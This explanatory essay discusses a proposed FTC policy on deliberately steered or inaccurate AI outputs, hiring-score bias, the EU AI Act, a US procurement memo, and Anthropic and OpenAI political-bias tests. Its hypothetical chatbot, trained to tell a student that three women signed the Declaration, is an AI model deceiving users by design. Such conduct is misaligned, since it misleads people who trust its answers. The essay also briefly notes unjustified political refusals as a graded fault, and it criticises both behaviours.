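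The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, replied jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). The groups argue that no unaltered model exists for developers to return to. A pre-trained model isn't much use for most tasks, and post-training always involves choices about which answers are better. The groups also note that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect, and that companies make different promises in the advertising it quotes. xAI sells its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which vaguely signals to users that accuracy isn't the only aim.

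The claim that accuracy is an incoherent standard for language models goes too far. It may be impossible to measure a model's overall accuracy, but many of its answers are plainly true or false, including the one in the FTC's example. The concern about who decides what is accurate is more convincing. The proposal singles out "equity" as a suspect aim, and a future FTC could use the same power against what models say about vaccines or the climate.

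Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, as covering claims about models but not statements by models. On that reading, which fits the exception for disclosure, a company could build a chatbot with strong political views as long as the company didn't promise otherwise. But the FTC thinks that selling a general-purpose AI system usually implies a promise of accuracy, so the company would have to advertise its chatbot's views prominently to be safe.

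Besides civil liberties groups, the proposal's critics included the International Center for Law & Economics, which examined what major AI providers tell their customers and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement. Sayyed (2026) was more supportive and agreed with the FTC that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, which hardly anyone disputes. If a vendor advertises a hiring program as free of bias but has never tested it, the FTC can act without any new legal theory.

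### A false fact and a hiring score

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many women signed the American Declaration of Independence. The chatbot says three, because its developer thinks history lessons neglect women and trained it to give that answer. All 56 signers were men. The student wanted a fact but got a falsehood, and had no way of knowing that the developer had chosen it. Every step of the FTC's argument applies here. The correction also defeats its own purpose, because it hides the exclusion that the developer wanted people to notice. The chatbot could have drawn attention to that exclusion accurately by answering "none" and adding that no women sat in the Congress that adopted the declaration.

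It can be hard to tell deliberate steering from ordinary error, even on plain matters of fact. Google deliberately tuned Gemini to produce diverse pictures, but the false pictures of German soldiers were an accident, so the case seems to fit both of the FTC's categories.

A request for a short history of the declaration is even harder, because any short history leaves out most of the facts. Including a paragraph on slavery might reflect the developer's politics or a sound judgement about what matters, and checking for false sentences wouldn't show which. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the FTC hasn't clearly defined terms such as "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives". That objection is strong when it concerns what a history should include, though weak for a plain fact such as the number of signers.

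It may be unclear what a hiring score is meant to measure. In one hypothetical example, an employer's managers have favoured men for years, although men and women do the job equally well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the managers hired | 60% | 30% |
| Share who would do the job well | 50% | 50% |
| Average score if trained on the managers' decisions | 60 | 30 |
| Average score if trained on job performance | 50 | 50 |

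The program trained on past decisions accurately reflects the managers' decisions, but as a measure of merit it rates men 10 points too high and women 20 points too low. Changing both groups' average scores to 50 corrects the measure of merit, though the scores then differ from the managers' decisions by those same amounts. An employer who buys a hiring program presumably wants people who will do the job well. Under the FTC's own test, which is based on what users want or reasonably expect, the corrected program is not deceptive, but a vendor who sold the uncorrected scores as a measure of ability would be deceiving the employer.

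The ACLU makes a similar point with a LinkedIn recommendation program that promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The ACLU concludes that civil rights laws help make AI outputs more accurate. They do in cases like these, but not always. Suppose instead that 50% of the men and 40% of the women would do the job well, because fewer of the women had been able to train on the machines. A vendor that raised women's average score from 40 to 50 to avoid a lawsuit would overstate their current chance of doing well. There might be good reasons to hire and train more women anyway, but an employer who read the score as a prediction would be misled.

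Discrimination law does not generally require vendors to falsify scores. Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a test that gives groups unequal results by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A score that accurately predicts performance has a good chance of meeting that standard, unless the employer could use an equally good alternative with less unequal results. If Colorado's new act relies on the same civil rights laws, it gives vendors less reason to falsify scores than the FTC fears. A nervous vendor might still adjust scores too much, because unequal results are more likely to lead to legal challenges than slightly inaccurate scores are.

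That pressure also comes from federal law, as a lawsuit against the software company Workday shows. Derek Mobley sued after being rejected for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening tools. In 2024 a federal court in California let his disparate impact claims proceed against Workday, although the employers did the hiring. In May 2025 the court allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. But vendors now have to consider the risk of such claims in every state, and the FTC can't remove that risk by overriding Colorado's law.

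### Checking for bias as a duty in the EU

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, companies that provide AI systems for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Their systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must state how the companies measured it. For the hiring program, that statement should show whether the company measured accuracy against the managers' decisions or against how well people did the work.

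Detecting a bias often requires sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, which European privacy law makes difficult to use. The AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The main conditions are:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- The provider protects the data, limits who can see them and doesn't pass them on.
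- The provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the permitted storage period ends.
- The provider keeps a record of why it needed them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The wider permission would make it easier to test general-purpose chatbots for bias, but more organisations would hold data that could do serious harm if it leaked.

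The AI Act sets a clearer duty to investigate bias than the FTC's proposal does, but it doesn't specify which fairness measure a provider should satisfy, or when an accurate difference between groups has to give way to equal treatment. Other laws and rulings decide that, as the European Court of Justice did when it stopped insurers from pricing by sex. A vendor could satisfy both the Act and the proposal by checking its data, correcting the scores and telling employers what it changed.

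### Neutrality in government contracts

The American government has also set conditions for the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply it. This memorandum from the White House budget office, known as M-26-04, has two principles:

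- Truth-seeking: models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

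New contracts for language models must include these principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. It may also ask for the vendor's bias tests, its standing instructions to the model and any changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would include those of Colorado or the EU. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

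The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that it may well be entitled to set such terms for its own purchases, but oppose extending them to everyone else through the FTC. The memorandum is also easier for a vendor to follow than the FTC's proposal, because it lists the documents an agency can request.

The two principles can conflict, though. The executive order's list of objectionable ideas includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Some claims about these ideas are political, but others are testable. If an official asks whether American employers treat Black and White applicants alike, a truthful model should report the many experiments in which employers responded less often to Black applicants. It should do so even if the answer pleases one party more. The model can still stay neutral on whether the government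 should respond with hiring preferences.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure even-handedness

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. A model is even-handed if its two answers are equally thorough, engaged and well argued. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and one of Anthropic's own models graded the answers.

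Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The small differences at the top mean little, particularly when a competitor's model does the grading. Anthropic also measured how often the answers acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus did so 46% of the time and Sonnet 28%, even though their even-handedness scores were nearly the same.

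OpenAI published a different test in October 2025. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model then looked for five faults:

- stating political opinions as the model's own
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting only one side when several are legitimate
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
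- refusing to engage with a political question without good reason

OpenAI reported that bias scores for its GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT answers aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

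The two tests would catch different faults. A model that wrote equally one-sided essays for each party on request could do well on Anthropic's main measure, which is reasonable because the user asked for one side. The same model would do badly on OpenAI's test if it answered a loaded question by adding to the user's anger. Neither test can prove that a model is neutral in general. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who warn that even a representative group of human raters would pass on the norms and biases of their society and time.

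### When balance is right and when it misleads

Equal treatment makes sense when people disagree because they value different things. Two people can agree on every medical fact about abortion and still disagree about whether it should be legal. A chatbot that talks to millions of people shouldn't push them all towards one answer, and a user who wants the best case for either side should get it.

Giving opposing views equal weight is misleading when the evidence has settled the question. Vaccines do not cause autism, and a chatbot that presented both views as reasonable would misinform parents about a decision that could harm their children. OpenAI's published rules for its models, which the ACLU quotes, call for answering factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources".

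A paired test can lower a model's score for being accurate. Suppose 90 of a test's 100 pairs concern values, and the other ten ask the model to explain why a settled fact is true and why it is false. An honest model would treat the 90 pairs evenly and the ten unevenly, so it would score 90%, while a model that argued for anything with equal conviction would score 100%. Developers should therefore leave such pairs out or grade them for accuracy. They should also publish the list of these pairs, because their own politics could influence what they count as settled.

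Many political questions involve disagreements about both facts and values. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, and the answer seems to depend on the size of the increase and where it applies. How many job losses would be acceptable in exchange for better pay is a question of values. A good answer reports the evidence and its uncertainty, even though the evidence may favour one side, and treats the value judgements evenly. Taking the midpoint between the parties' positions would be wrong for both questions, since a party can change its position without any change in the evidence.

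### What disclosure can and cannot cure

In the example where 40% of the women would do the job well, the vendor could show employers both the original score of 40 and the adjusted score of 50, with the reason for the change, so that they know what they are buying. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC hasn't made clear whether a general statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough. It shouldn't be, because an employer couldn't tell from it which scores changed or by how much.

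Disclosing the bias to the employer wouldn't help a woman whose score is too low because managers used to favour men. Disclosure may prevent deception, but it doesn't make unlawful discrimination lawful.

Disclosure also doesn't make a false answer useful. A chatbot could display a permanent warning that it sometimes changes historical facts for the sake of equality. This might satisfy the FTC, but the student would still have the wrong number of signers, and readers of the student's essay would see that number without the warning.

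Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. The proposal is sensible because the prompts already exist and publishing them doesn't force a company to describe its values in the government's terms. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. But a system prompt doesn't show how post-training changed the model. For example, researchers found that many models prefer women's and Black applicants' CVs, and that preference probably isn't written in any instruction.

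The FTC's focus on deliberate choices could discourage companies from testing their models for bias. A developer that never tests has nothing to disclose and can call any bias a technical limitation, while one that finds a bias and removes it has made a deliberate choice and might wonder whether the FTC will call it steering. The FTC could fix this by making clear in its final statement that a correction is not deceptive when it brings the output closer to what the user asked for.
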